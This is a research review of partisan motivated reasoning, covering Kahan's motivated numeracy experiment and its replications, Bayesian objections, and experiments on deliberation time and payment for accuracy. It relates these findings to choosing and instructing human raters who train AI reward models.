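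On this view, how a rater uses the time matters more than its length. A rater who spends ten minutes thinking alone could become more confident in a first impression, while arguing with a capable opponent for the same time could correct it. If Kahan is right, such an opponent may help less, because a rater protecting a group identity also has a motive to reject good objections.

### The case for thinking more

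On the classical account of reasoning, most errors come from quick intuitions that people fail to examine. For example, they accept a headline because it seems familiar or plausible. Deliberation gives them a chance to notice that the claim is absurd or conflicts with something else they know. They may still favor their own party after deliberating, but deliberation would not be the cause of that bias.

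Bago and colleagues contrast this account with Kahan's and summarise the evidence for each. People who score higher on tests of reflective thinking are better at telling true headlines from false ones, whether or not the headlines suit their politics. But people with stronger numerical skills are more divided on issues such as climate change. Both findings are correlations, and reflective or numerate people may also differ from others in education, political interest or prior knowledge of an issue, any of which could affect their answers.

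Bago and colleagues therefore argue for varying how much the same people deliberate and measuring how their judgments change. They note that other theories of motivated reasoning, including Mercier and Sperber's, may make different predictions from Kahan's. A result against Kahan's account would not rule out every kind of motivated reasoning.

### The size of partisan bias

The most careful estimate of partisan bias comes from *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018), which combined 51 American experiments with more than 18,000 participants. The team included only experiments that gave people closely matched information that either suited or challenged their politics. In one, Democrats and Republicans rated identical welfare policies more favorably when they believed their own party supported them. The team left out Taber and Lodge's work because the arguments for each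 side differed too much in content.

The average correlation between whether information suited people's politics and how favorably they judged it was 0.245. If half of all judgments were favorable, and welcome and unwelcome information were equally common, that correlation would mean people judged about 62% of the welcome information favorably and 38% of the unwelcome information. The correlation was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, a difference too small to show that either side was more biased.

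A newer review, *Partisan Bias in Political Judgment* by Ditto, Celniker and colleagues (2024), also finds robust favoritism towards people's own side. The meta-analysis did not examine research time, so neither its overall average nor its figures for the two sides show whether the bias grows or shrinks with more of it.

### The Bayesian objection

The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Jost objected that these experiments measure rational updating of beliefs rather than bias. Someone with good reason to believe that a policy works should doubt a study showing that it fails, just as someone in an ordinary room should doubt a thermometer that reads 60°C. This doubt doesn't require wanting the policy to work or being loyal to a group that supports it.

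Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a belief in response to evidence, shows how this works:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose Ann gives a claim a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, and Bob gives it 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. Both read a report supporting the claim and give the report a likelihood ratio of 3. Ann's odds rise to 12 to 1, a probability of 0.92, and Bob's rise to 3 to 4, or 0.43, so the gap between their probabilities shrinks from 0.6 to 0.49.

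But Bob may not trust the source. If he thinks the report is no evidence either way, his ratio is 1 and his belief doesn't change. If he thinks the source is more likely to publish such reports when the claim is false, he might use a ratio of 1/2 and believe the claim less.

| Bob's likelihood ratio | Ann's belief afterwards | Bob's belief afterwards | Gap (0.60 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
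| 1 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| 1/2 | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.81 |

The gap grows in the last two rows, though neither person has to want a particular answer. It can also grow when two people trust the source equally. If they start at 0.5 and 0.1 and both use a ratio of 3, they end at 0.75 and 0.25, so the gap widens from 0.4 to 0.5.

More research repeats this process. If Ann and Bob read three independent reports and both use a ratio of 3 each time, Ann reaches 0.99 and Bob reaches 0.87, so they almost agree. If Bob instead uses 1/2 each time, he falls to 0.03 while Ann still reaches 0.99. Extra research time could therefore bring raters closer together if they trust the same sources and drive them further apart if they don't.

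Druckman and McGrath (2018) accept in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation* that motivated reasoning may be common, but argue that most of the data from research on climate change would look the same if people were trying to be accurate and disagreed about whom to believe. Someone trying to be accurate can distrust a source because of its record, but should not trust it less simply because its conclusion is unwelcome. An experimenter who sees only that a Republican rejected a climate report cannot tell whether the reason was the source's record or the unwelcome conclusion.

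People can also be wrong without motivated reasoning. Druckman and McGrath describe an experiment in which a video promoting a climate conspiracy theory misled liberals and conservatives alike.

### Evidence for a motive

Some experimental designs can partly separate motives from prior beliefs. Ditto and colleagues included only experiments that closely matched the information and asked people about its quality, rather than whether they accepted its conclusion. They concede that this cannot completely exclude a Bayesian explanation. Ditto also replied to Baron and Jost in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019) that laypeople regard the results as bias, but even if they do, that does not show what caused the results. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that the standard designs often cannot support the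 conclusion that a political motive changed people's reasoning.

Hutmacher and colleagues describe an experiment by Celniker and Ditto that measured beliefs and wishes separately. Participants said whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it, then judged the methods of an invented study of the policy. Only some of them knew the study's results. Both prior beliefs and wishes contributed to biased judgments. However, people may have believed the policy worked because they liked it, or liked it because they believed it worked.

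Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski, in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation* (2026), avoided this difficulty by randomly assigning 1,411 Americans in two experiments new loyalties unrelated to what they already knew. The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* describes one version, in which a fake personality test put people in Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. They then judged statements such as a claim that Spain had won more Nobel Prizes than Greece. People more readily accepted statements favorable to their own team than those favorable to the other, although the teams did not differ in prior knowledge.

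This is good evidence that identity alone can bias a judgment. The loyalties were trivial, so real parties might produce a stronger effect. But people who do not know how many Nobel Prizes Spain has won have to guess, and a preference may sway a guess more easily than a judgment they have checked. The experiment does not show how much of the bias would remain after a few minutes of research.

Participants in *Facts Over Partisanship* (2025) initially gave more weight to information from their own side, but learned to trust credible sources regardless of party once they received outside feedback. Raters on contested questions may never get such feedback, so searching for longer would not necessarily teach them which of their usual sources are unreliable.

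### The backfire effect

Because Bob's ratio is 1/2, evidence for a claim makes him believe it less, which researchers call a backfire or backlash effect. If this were common, showing raters evidence against their party's view would be risky.

In three experiments, Guess and Coppock tested whether evidence against people's views strengthens those views. About 2,100 people saw a study linking strict gun laws to less gun violence, a study linking them to more, or neither. About 1,200 watched videos about raising the minimum wage, and nearly 700 read studies on the death penalty. Arguments for raising the minimum wage increased the wage people favored by about $1.50 among Democrats and $0.80 among Republicans. Arguments against raising it lowered the wage they favored by about $1.40 and $1.05, respectively. Both parties moved towards the evidence in each case, though how far depended on the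 person and the argument.

Across the three experiments, Guess and Coppock found only one sign of backlash, among people who did not consider gun control important. It was weak, and it disappeared once they corrected for the number of comparisons. People with extreme views showed no backlash, nor did Democrats or Republicans as groups.

Some experiments have found backfire. In one reported by Druckman and McGrath, Republicans read messages calling for government action on climate change. Three of the eight messages reduced their support for action, and none increased it. The messages were political appeals from former members of Congress, and a Republican might reasonably treat some of them as coming from an opponent. So backfire seems possible but unusual, and raters who read evidence against their party's view are more likely to shift towards the evidence or keep their view unchanged. They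 could still rate the evidence unfairly, or avoid it if they choose their own reading.

### Rival predictions about research time

These accounts make different predictions for each kind of research time. Bago and colleagues state what the classical and identity-protective accounts predict for thinking longer. The rest of the table extends the reasoning to searching and to reading evidence that someone else chose.

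| Account | Thinking longer | Searching for evidence | Reading supplied evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity-protective | Concordance effect grows | Raters find support for their party's view | Raters explain away unwelcome evidence, especially if they are skilled |
| Argumentative | Raters grow surer of their first answer | Much the same, unless they meet good objections | Opposing arguments can correct mistakes |
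| Classical | Raters reject more false claims, whichever party they suit | Discernment rises if the sources are sound | Discernment rises if the evidence is sound |
| Bayesian | Little change, unless raters recall something relevant | Depends on which sources they find and trust | Beliefs converge if both parties trust the evidence and there is enough of it |

Suppose that raters making quick judgments accept 50% of the false claims that suit their own party and 30% of those that suit the other party. If thinking longer changes these figures to 60% and 20%, it has deepened the bias, as Kahan would predict. If the figures fall to 35% and 15%, raters have become more accurate, as the classical account predicts, but no less partisan, because the concordance effect (the gap between the two figures) is still 20 points.

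## Are people with stronger reasoning skills more partisan in reading evidence?

When people read the same political evidence, the best reasoners should disagree most if people use reasoning to defend their group's beliefs, and least if partisan mistakes come from poor reasoning. Kahan and colleagues tested both predictions using a small table of numbers. They found more disagreement among the better reasoners, and many people have since cited the result as evidence that skill makes partisanship worse. Later experiments mostly support the weaker claim that partisans misread unwelcome data whatever their skill.

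### The skin cream and the gun ban

In spring 2013, the polling firm YouGov recruited 1,111 American adults for the experiment. The participants took a nine-question test of numeracy, meaning skill with numbers and the habit of thinking carefully about them. Three of the questions had an answer that seems obvious but is wrong. On average, participants got 3.7 of the nine questions right.

Each person then saw the results of one invented study. In one version, researchers had given a new skin cream to some patients with a rash but not to others, and counted how many in each group got better or worse within two weeks. Participants saw only the four counts. The table below adds the totals and percentages.

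| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Total | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 298 | 74.8% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 128 | 83.6% |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than those who didn't. A higher percentage of patients got better without the cream, but most people take one of two shortcuts that suggest it works. They compare the 223 users who got better with either the 75 users who got worse or the 107 non-users who got better. The first comparison ignores the patients who didn't use the cream, and the second ignores the fact that more than twice as many patients used it as didn't.

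Kahan and colleagues picked the numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* points out that comparing fractions takes more time and effort than the everyday task of comparing whole numbers.

A second version swapped the column headings, which reversed the correct answer. The other two versions used the same numbers for a study of cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns.

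| Heading above 223 and 107 | Tempting answer | Correct answer | Whose view the correct answer suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rash got better | The cream helps | The cream does harm | Neither party's |
| Rash got worse | The cream does harm | The cream helps | Neither party's |
| Crime fell | The ban reduces crime | The ban increases crime | Conservative Republicans' |
| Crime rose | The ban increases crime | The ban reduces crime | Liberal Democrats' |

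Participants only had to say what the invented data showed, so a supporter of gun control could correctly answer that the data linked the ban to more crime without changing their mind about real gun laws.

Overall, 59% of participants chose the wrong answer, which is worse than chance. In the skin-cream versions, party made no difference and numeracy helped, but only 48% of the more numerate half answered correctly. Accuracy reached 75% only among roughly the top tenth, who got at least seven of the nine numeracy questions right. In the gun-ban versions, even this group was right only 57% of the time.

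Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to compare partisans who answered seven numeracy questions correctly with partisans who answered three correctly. In the low-scoring group, people whose side the data favored were 25 percentage points more likely to read the data correctly than people on the other side. In the high-scoring group, the difference was 45 points. That 20-point increase has a margin of error of 16 points, so the true increase could be quite small.

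The gap grew because numeracy helped people much more when the correct answer fit their politics. When the data linked the ban to more crime, high numeracy raised a conservative's chance of reading them correctly by 21 percentage points and a liberal's by 11. When the data linked the ban to less crime, it raised a liberal's chance by 32 points and a conservative's by only 3.

To explain this, Kahan and colleagues propose that everyone first reaches an answer through a shortcut and, however numerate they are, accepts it if they like it. People who dislike the answer look again, but only the numerate ones work out the right answer. This would be an example of identity-protective cognition.

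*Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024) argues that, under this explanation, partisanship motivates people to reason but does not distort their reasoning. A numerate liberal who rejects the tempting answer and compares the percentages has reasoned correctly. Partisanship affects only the decision to check one answer and not another. If this is what happens, requiring raters to check every answer might reduce the bias, because the checking itself is sound.

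### Attempts to repeat the result

Kahan and Ellen Peters, another member of the original team, repeated the experiment with 1,596 people and got the same result. An Australian study of 504 people also reproduced it using climate data. Most other teams have had less success in reproducing the result.

In *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, Ballarini and Sloman (2017) gave 76 Brown University students nine problems each, on political and neutral subjects. The students read data more accurately when it fit their views, but more numerate students were no more biased than the rest. The main analysis covered only 55 students, and 1% of the original 76 called themselves conservative.

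Kahan objected that such a small, uniform group could not test his finding, and that readers would still count the study as a failed replication. Sloman conceded that the study could have included more people and more conservatives, but he stood by the report. Ballarini agreed that they should have used a word other than "replication". The emails appear in the blog post *Failure of failure to replicate*.

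In a guest post on Kahan's website, Mark Brandt explained why giving each student several problems did not make up for the small sample. Extra problems help researchers compare kinds of problems, but testing whether numerate people are more biased than others requires enough people at each level of numeracy. Kahan was right about this study, and its failure to find an effect of numeracy is very weak evidence that there is none. His objection applies less to the larger studies that followed.

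*Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) tested 746 people, mostly British. Some saw the skin-cream data, and others saw the same numbers presented as a test of whether stricter immigration rules reduced radicalisation. People's general views about hierarchy and individualism affected how they read the immigration data, but the effect was no larger among the more numerate. The sample was less than half the planned 1,600, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

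Everyone in this study first spent about ten minutes researching medicine or immigration policy online. They were right 43% of the time, close to the 41% in the original experiment. The study had no comparison group that skipped the research, so this is weak evidence that research fails. Participants also could not have learned online how to read the table, because it was invented and they had not yet seen it.

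*A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), by Persson and colleagues, repeated the original experiment under a plan published in advance, with a sample large enough to detect the effect. Some later researchers call the result mixed, while others list it among the studies that did not find the effect.

*The effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19* (Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina, 2022) asked 3,050 Americans in May 2021, when masks were a partisan issue, to read invented data on mask mandates. It offered two-thirds of them $1 for a correct answer. Among those not offered money, an estimated 45% of people with low numeracy would read welcome data correctly and 41% would read unwelcome data correctly, a bias of 4 points. For people with high numeracy, the estimates were 49% and 34%, a bias of 15 points.

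This looks like Kahan's pattern, but the difference between the two groups just missed statistical significance. Among the people who could earn $1, the bias was about −1 point at low numeracy and 9 points at high numeracy, a statistically significant difference. The study would be more fairly described as weak evidence in Kahan's favor than as a failed replication, which is how other researchers count it.

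Chung and colleagues found partisan bias among unpaid participants only when they saw the data before taking the numeracy test. Taking the test first may make people more careful, but it does not reliably remove the bias. In a later study, a nationally representative sample took the test first and still showed partisan bias.

Kahan had suggested that replications failed because they used small samples of whoever was available. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) therefore used 2,355 people from a panel chosen at random to represent the country. One of the original researchers confirmed that the panel was representative enough. Each participant read data on gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes, with the same four numbers as in the original study.

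People were 9.3 points more likely to read the data correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. More numerate people were more accurate, and numeracy helped almost exactly as much with unwelcome data as with welcome data. On gun control, Kahan's original topic, the less numerate half showed a bias of 19 points and the more numerate half about 2. This is the opposite of Kahan's pattern, but the difference between the halves was not statistically significant. Only the results on taxes resembled Kahan's, and they were not significant either.

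In *Motivated reasoning when assessing the effects of refugee intake* (2022), Lind, Erlandsson and colleagues found clear bias in an experiment where 1,015 Swedish adults read data on refugees and crime. But in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022), Maguire and colleagues found no partisan bias in an experiment where 1,114 Democrats and Republicans read data on topics such as masks, lockdowns and vaccines.

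| Study | Sample | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahan and colleagues | 1,111 US adults | Gun bans and crime | Bias of 25 points at low numeracy and 45 at high |
| Ballarini and Sloman | 76 US students, 55 in the main analysis | Nine problems each, political and neutral | Bias, no larger among the numerate; sample too small |
| Connor and colleagues | 746 people, mostly British | Immigration rules and radicalisation, after ten minutes of online research | Bias, no larger among the numerate |
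| Persson and colleagues | Large preregistered sample | Repeat of the original | Described as mixed or failed |
| Chung and colleagues | 3,050 US adults | Mask mandates, with $1 for accuracy for some | Bias larger among the numerate, but significantly so only with payment |
| Lind and colleagues | 1,015 Swedish adults | Refugees and crime | Clear bias; others list it as not finding the numeracy effect |
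| Maguire and colleagues | 1,114 Democrats and Republicans | Several COVID-19 topics | No partisan bias |
| Stagnaro and colleagues | 2,355 US adults, representative | Five political topics | Bias of 9.3 points, no larger among the numerate |

### Two claims under one name

Researchers have used "motivated numeracy" for two claims: that partisans misread data they don't like, and that partisans who are better with numbers do this more. Connor and colleagues say they reproduced the effect, but they mean only the first claim. Stagnaro and colleagues list the same study as a failed replication because it did not support the second.

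This partly explains why counts of successful and failed replications differ. Connor and colleagues also count a set of experiments by Khanna and Sood as a successful replication. Chung and colleagues point out that those experiments had no participants with low numeracy and did not examine how numeracy and ideology interact, so they could not have tested the second claim.

The first claim has held up fairly well. Researchers have found the bias in the United States, Britain and Sweden, and on several topics. But it is usually smaller than in the original experiment, and the COVID-19 results show that it doesn't always appear when people read data on a politically sensitive subject. Stagnaro and colleagues found that political identity still made a difference of 8.1 points after they accounted for people's prior beliefs about the topic, which a Bayesian might offer as an explanation instead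 of party loyalty.

The second claim has held up poorly. The original result had a wide margin of error, and the largest representative study found that bias hardly varied with numeracy. Chung and colleagues' results do not rule out that skill makes bias worse on some topics. A newer study, *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, found bias but could not determine whether numeracy changed it. Still, there is no good reason to expect that skilled raters will usually be more biased than unskilled ones.

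Surveys also link numeracy to sharper partisan division over climate change and nuclear power. The failed replications tested how people read a table in an experiment, so they do not cast doubt on the surveys. But numerate people could read new data as fairly as anyone else and still hold more partisan beliefs, perhaps because they have read more of their party's arguments.

### Skill is not the same as time

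Even if people with stronger reasoning skills were always more partisan, this would not show that giving a rater more time makes that rater more partisan. A difference between people can go in the opposite direction from a change within one person.

Suppose a rater with strong reasoning skills shows a concordance effect of 30 points after one minute and 20 points after ten. A less skilled rater, who also cares less about politics, shows an effect of 10 points after one minute and 5 after ten. The more skilled rater is more partisan at both times, but both raters become less partisan with more time.

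Skilled people may also differ from others in education or political interest, and an extra ten minutes won't change either or give people a skill they lack. A numerate rater might compare the percentages in half a minute, while someone who doesn't know to compare them could study the table for an hour and still misread it.

Under Kahan's explanation, extra research time could widen or narrow the partisan gap, depending on how raters use it. If they only look for mistakes in unwelcome answers, the gap will grow because skilled raters will find more of them. Requiring raters to use the time to check every answer should shrink the gap, because the skilled ones will also discover that some welcome answers are wrong.

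Ballarini and Sloman's experiment provides some evidence for the second possibility. Before answering, half the students had to choose the best of several interpretations of the data, which included the two shortcuts and the correct comparison. The effects depended on numeracy:

| | Accuracy without this step | Accuracy with it | Bias without it | Bias with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More numerate students | 43% | 68% | 25 points | 3 points |
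| Less numerate students | 28% | 13% | 26 points | 11 points |

The numerate students became more accurate and almost unbiased. The less numerate students also became less biased, but only because they gave wrong answers more consistently, whichever side the data favored. These figures are only suggestive because there were so few students, and some of the students may have guessed that the experiment was about bias.

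### Selecting raters by test score

A developer could give applicants a reasoning test and hire those who score highest. The experiments disagree about how much this would help.

| If the results resemble those of | Accuracy of a politically balanced pool | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|
| Kahan and colleagues | Rises by about 16 to 18 points | Widens by about 20 points |
| Stagnaro and colleagues | Rises | Stays about the same |
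| Chung and colleagues, unpaid group | Does not rise | Widens by about 12 points, though this could be chance |

The first row is consistent with Kahan's experiment, in which numeracy helped both parties on average, though it helped more when the correct answer was welcome. When the data linked the gun ban to more crime, the two parties' gains were 21 and 11 points, an average of 16. When the data linked it to less crime, the gains were 32 and 3 points, an average of 17.5. A balanced pool of numerate raters would therefore disagree more along party lines but still be right more often, which is better for a reward model.

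A low passing score may achieve little, though. In the original experiment, most people in the more numerate half still misread even the skin-cream data. If raters prefer the AI answer that matches their own reading, a pool that is right 48% of the time will train the reward model slightly towards the wrong answer. The top tenth read the gun-ban data correctly 57% of the time, so they would train it towards the right answer. But a developer who wanted to hire only people like them might have to reject nine out of ten applicants.

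Choosing raters by test score can also change the political balance of the pool. In Kahan's sample, people on the right scored slightly higher on numeracy than people on the left. In the mostly British sample, people with more liberal views scored higher. A developer that hired only by score could therefore get a pool that leaned left or right, depending on where it recruited and which test it used. Since skill does not reliably reduce partisan bias, the developer would still need to balance the parties among those who passed.

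The test should also measure the skills the work requires. Numeracy helps raters judge an answer that depends on comparing crime rates, but many disputed answers depend on whether a quotation is genuine or a source is reliable. None of these experiments show that people who are good with numbers are better at judging quotations or sources.

For questions that depend on numbers, making the evidence easier to read may be cheaper than hiring only raters who can work out the numbers themselves. *Motivated Numeracy* (Lindholm, Isohanni and Svenson, 2023), a study presented as a conference poster, found that people's first conclusions favored their own ideology, but that this bias fell significantly when they saw a simplified version of the same problem. A developer could show raters that 74.8% of one group and 83.6% of the other got better.

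## What changes when people are made to think longer or paid to be accurate?

When people have time to think, they believe fewer false headlines but still favor their own party's headlines about as much as before. But paying them for correct answers, or just asking them to be accurate, reduces partisan bias by about a quarter on average. None of these gives people new information, so if their answers improve, they must be using what they already know more carefully or reporting it more honestly.

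Experimenters either choose at random who gets more time or is paid for accuracy, or compare the same person's judgments before and after thinking. Differences in education or political interest are therefore unlikely to explain the results, though they might in studies that compare skilled people with unskilled ones.

### Quick and slow judgments of headlines

Bago and colleagues recruited 1,012 people for their main headline experiment through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. About 600 of them judged each headline twice, first with the seven-second limit and the memory task, and then without either. People in a pre-test had taken seven seconds on average just to read a headline, so participants had almost no time to think before the first judgment. The other 400 or so judged each headline once, at their own pace.

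The team first tried the procedure on 623 other people with politically neutral headlines, and thinking again made them better at telling true headlines from false ones. The same happened with the political headlines. After thinking again, people believed fewer of the false ones and about as many of the true ones as before.

Thinking again improved people's judgments of political headlines by 0.36 in log-odds, the scale on which a reward model measures the difference between two answers. This means the odds of believing a false headline fell by about 30% relative to the odds of believing a true one. Someone who at first believed 30% of the false headlines would believe about 23% of them after thinking again, if their belief in the true ones stayed the same.

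Kahan's theory predicts that thinking increases the concordance effect. The estimated change was close to zero (0.004 on the same scale, p = 0.96), but the margin of error was about 0.16 either way, not much smaller than the concordance effect of 0.21. The experiment therefore rules out a large change but not a modest one. People also favored their own side in the seven-second answers, so they did not need slow reasoning to be partisan.

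People who answered only once, without being rushed, believed more of the true headlines that suited the other party than people who were rushed. The extra time made no difference to belief in true headlines that suited their own party. This result is slightly more hopeful, because it suggests that rushing made people more partisan, at least about true news.

People who gave a quick answer and then reconsidered did not get the full benefit of the extra time. On headlines that suited the other party, their second answers stayed too close to their first, and they still believed more of the false headlines and fewer of the true ones than people who had never given a quick answer. A developer who asks raters for a first impression and then gives them time to reconsider might get worse final ratings than one who asks only once, after raters have had time to think.

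In this experiment, thinking longer probably meant a matter of seconds. People could take as long as they liked over the second answer, but nothing made them think for long, and they had 16 headlines to get through. A rater with a minute per answer already has far more time than the rushed group had. The results therefore support not rushing raters more strongly than they support giving them an hour. The participants were also not a representative sample and believed few of the false headlines to begin with, so people who are more easily misled might respond differently.

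### Arguments about climate change

A reader can use general knowledge to reject an absurd headline, but an AI answer that cites several studies is harder to judge. Thinking about that answer has a different effect from thinking about the headline.

In *Reasoning about climate change* (2023), Bago, Rand and Pennycook report two experiments with 1,007 and 1,266 Americans. Each person read six paragraph-length arguments, three for and three against the view that human activity is causing harmful climate change, and rated their agreement with each from 0 to 100. One opposing argument cited four studies to claim that recent warming was within the natural range. None of the arguments mentioned a party or politician. Some people, chosen at random, had 28 seconds per argument, about the average reading time, and had to remember a dot pattern as they read. The others had no time limit.

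The team also asked people which party they preferred and whether they believed human activity changes the climate. The two answers were only moderately correlated (0.34 in the first experiment and 0.44 in the second), and most Republicans accepted human-caused climate change, so the team could separate the effect of party from the effect of prior belief.

Once the team accounted for prior beliefs, thinking greatly increased the effect of those beliefs but did not increase the effect of party in either experiment. The table shows how much more or less people who had time to think agreed with the opposing arguments.

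| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who accepted climate change | −8.1 points | −8.5 points |
| Everyone who denied it | +13.2 points | +10.1 points |
| Republicans who accepted it | −6.2 points | −5.9 points |
| Republicans who denied it | +14.3 points | +13.8 points |

Only about 15% of participants denied climate change, so the figures for deniers are less precise. But the pattern was the same both times. Republicans who had time to think moved in opposite directions depending on what they already believed.

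Thinking had no clear effect on how people rated the arguments supporting climate change, perhaps because these were too familiar to need much thought. In a further survey of 4,733 people, the supporting arguments were more familiar than the opposing ones. Thinking had generally increased the effect of prior beliefs most for the arguments that this survey found least familiar.

Among people with similar prior beliefs, Republicans were less receptive than Democrats to the supporting arguments relative to the opposing ones, but thinking did not make this difference larger. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance in the second experiment.

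The results also help explain why reflective people can look more partisan. In a pilot study, people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more divided by party over the same arguments. The link disappeared once the team accounted for prior beliefs, which suggests reflective people were relying more on what they already believed about the climate than on their party.

A Bayesian would expect people to judge an unfamiliar argument by what they already believe. But people making excuses for a cherished belief would do much the same, and Bago and colleagues accept that their results cannot distinguish the two explanations. They favor the first, partly because people defending a belief should defend it hardest where it is strongest, presumably against familiar arguments. This evidence is indirect, and party could also be the original source of the beliefs, for example through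 the news people watch.

The reason matters less to a developer, who trains on the ratings without correcting for raters' prior beliefs. Suppose that 25% of Republicans and 5% of Democrats deny climate change, and that thinking lowers believers' agreement with a misleading argument by 8 points and raises deniers' agreement by 13. Average agreement falls by about 3 points among Republicans and 7 among Democrats. Both parties become more accurate, but the gap between them grows by about 4 points.

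The gain in accuracy depends on most raters already being right. With the same shifts, thinking longer would make the average rating worse if more than 38% of the pool held the false belief. For many disputed claims the share is likely to be higher than that, especially if the pool leans towards the party the claim favours. The main results should therefore not reassure a developer whose raters judge detailed arguments. If those raters can't check the evidence, more time may only make their ratings fit their existing beliefs more closely.

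### Payment for correct answers

If people give partisan answers because they have little reason to be careful, a small reward for accuracy should change their answers. *You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) tested this in two nationally representative surveys, with 618 people in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008. The questions asked for figures such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the share of Americans without health insurance. Some people could earn $1 per correct answer in the first survey, or $2 in the second. A time limit on each question made it hard to look up answers.

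George W. Bush was president during both surveys, so Republicans had a motive to make the economy look better than it was and Democrats had a motive to make it look worse. Partisan bias here means the share of answers that were wrong in favor of the person's party, minus the share that were wrong in the other direction. Across both surveys, bias was 11.5 points without payment and 6.1 points with it.

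The 2008 survey also tested a free alternative, telling some people that the questions had right and wrong answers and that accuracy was very important to the research.

| 2008 survey | Errors that suited own party | Correct answers | Errors that suited the other party | Partisan bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 38.3% | 33.2% | 28.4% | 9.9 points |
| Request for accuracy | 34.9% | 33.5% | 31.6% | 3.4 points |
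| $2 per correct answer | 34.1% | 35.7% | 30.3% | 3.8 points |

(Some differences do not match the columns exactly because of rounding.)

The request reduced bias as much as the money did, and adding it to a rater's instructions would cost very little. But it hardly raised the share of correct answers, and mainly split the errors more evenly between those favoring each party. This would help if most raters were from one party. In a balanced pool, errors favoring each party would largely cancel out anyway, so the request would do little for the average rating.

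Prior and colleagues also found signs that political wording weakens these incentives. Half the people in the 2008 survey saw the same questions with a reference to President Bush added. Bias was somewhat larger in this group, and payment and the request for accuracy had about half as much effect. Neither difference was statistically significant. Still, questions to a chatbot often name a president or a party, so a request for accuracy might reduce bias less on those questions than on a neutral question about unemployment.

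People who knew more about politics were more biased when they had no incentive to be accurate. Paying people to be accurate removed this link, because it mainly affected those who knew more. People who knew little may have wanted the money just as much, but they had less correct information to draw on.

Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, ran similar experiments and found an even larger effect. According to Prior and colleagues, payment for correct answers cut the gap between Democrats and Republicans by slightly more than half. In their second experiment, Bullock and colleagues also paid people for saying "don't know", and the gap shrank further. This suggests that some people know they don't know the answer, but give their party's answer if they have to choose. Raters who have to prefer one of two AI answers are in a similar position,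 so a developer could reward them for admitting they are unsure.

Payment also affects judgments of news. In four experiments with 3,364 Americans, researchers offered some participants up to $1 for correctly judging 16 political headlines. Payment reduced partisan bias by about 30%, almost entirely because people became more willing to believe true headlines that suited the other party. In the first experiment, unpaid participants believed 38% of these headlines and paid participants believed 52%. Payment had no significant effect on belief in false headlines. By contrast, when Bago and colleagues gave people time to think again, the extra time mainly reduced belief in false headlines. Combining time and payment may therefore work better than using either alone.

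Payment improved overall accuracy only slightly. In the first experiment, paid participants judged 11.0 of the 16 headlines correctly, compared with 10.4 for unpaid participants. A short message about the value of accuracy, with a promise of feedback, also increased belief in true headlines from the other side, by about 9 points compared with 14 for payment. The message did not clearly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones.

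In one of these experiments, some participants earned money both for accuracy and for predicting which headlines their own party would like. They improved less than half as much as participants paid only for accuracy. Asking raters to judge what is true and what users will like at the same time could create a similar conflict.

Paying raters for accuracy also requires an answer key. A developer could mix in questions with known answers and pay for accuracy on those, but raters might learn to guess what the fact-checkers think. Few participants in the headline experiments said they had answered against their own beliefs to earn the money, but raters who do the work every day would have more time to learn which answers tend to be counted as correct, and more to gain from doing so.

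### Expressive responding

If paying someone a dollar to be accurate changes their answer about the unemployment rate, they may not have believed their first answer. When people give their side's answer without believing it, researchers call it expressive responding, or sometimes cheerleading. For example, a Republican who knows that unemployment has risen under a Republican president might show support for the president by saying it has fallen.

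Payment can also change the answers of people who were responding sincerely. As Prior and colleagues point out, a Democrat who doesn't know the unemployment rate may assume that it is high because the president is a Republican. Money might make that person guess more carefully. The distinction between cheerleading and guessing matters for research time because a cheerleader already knows the answer and only needs an incentive to give it, while someone who is guessing needs to look it up.

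Researchers disagree about how much of the partisan gap in factual beliefs comes from insincere answers. Bullock and colleagues concluded that the gap "may be more illusory than real". But a study by Peterson and Iyengar, which Dolan (2020) describes in *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading*, found that the disagreements appear genuine. In *Telling the truth about believing the lies*, Berinsky (2017) tried several ways of discouraging insincere answers about political rumors, including the false claim that Barack Obama is a Muslim, and found only limited insincerity.

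Reviews of the evidence also differ. In *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, Bullock and Lenz (2019) argue that partisan gaps often do not reflect sincere, considered beliefs, but that the cause is hard to determine. In *Expressive Survey Responding*, Malka and Adelman (2022) find little clear evidence that people answer insincerely on divisive issues.

The best overall estimate comes from the political scientist Matthew Graham, who reanalysed 44 studies with 242 survey questions. Payment and other methods of discouraging expressive responding reduced partisan bias by about 25% on average, according to *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias*. Even without these methods, the average Democrat's and the average Republican's answers followed a similar pattern across the questions, with a correlation of 0.81. With them, the correlation rose to 0.86.

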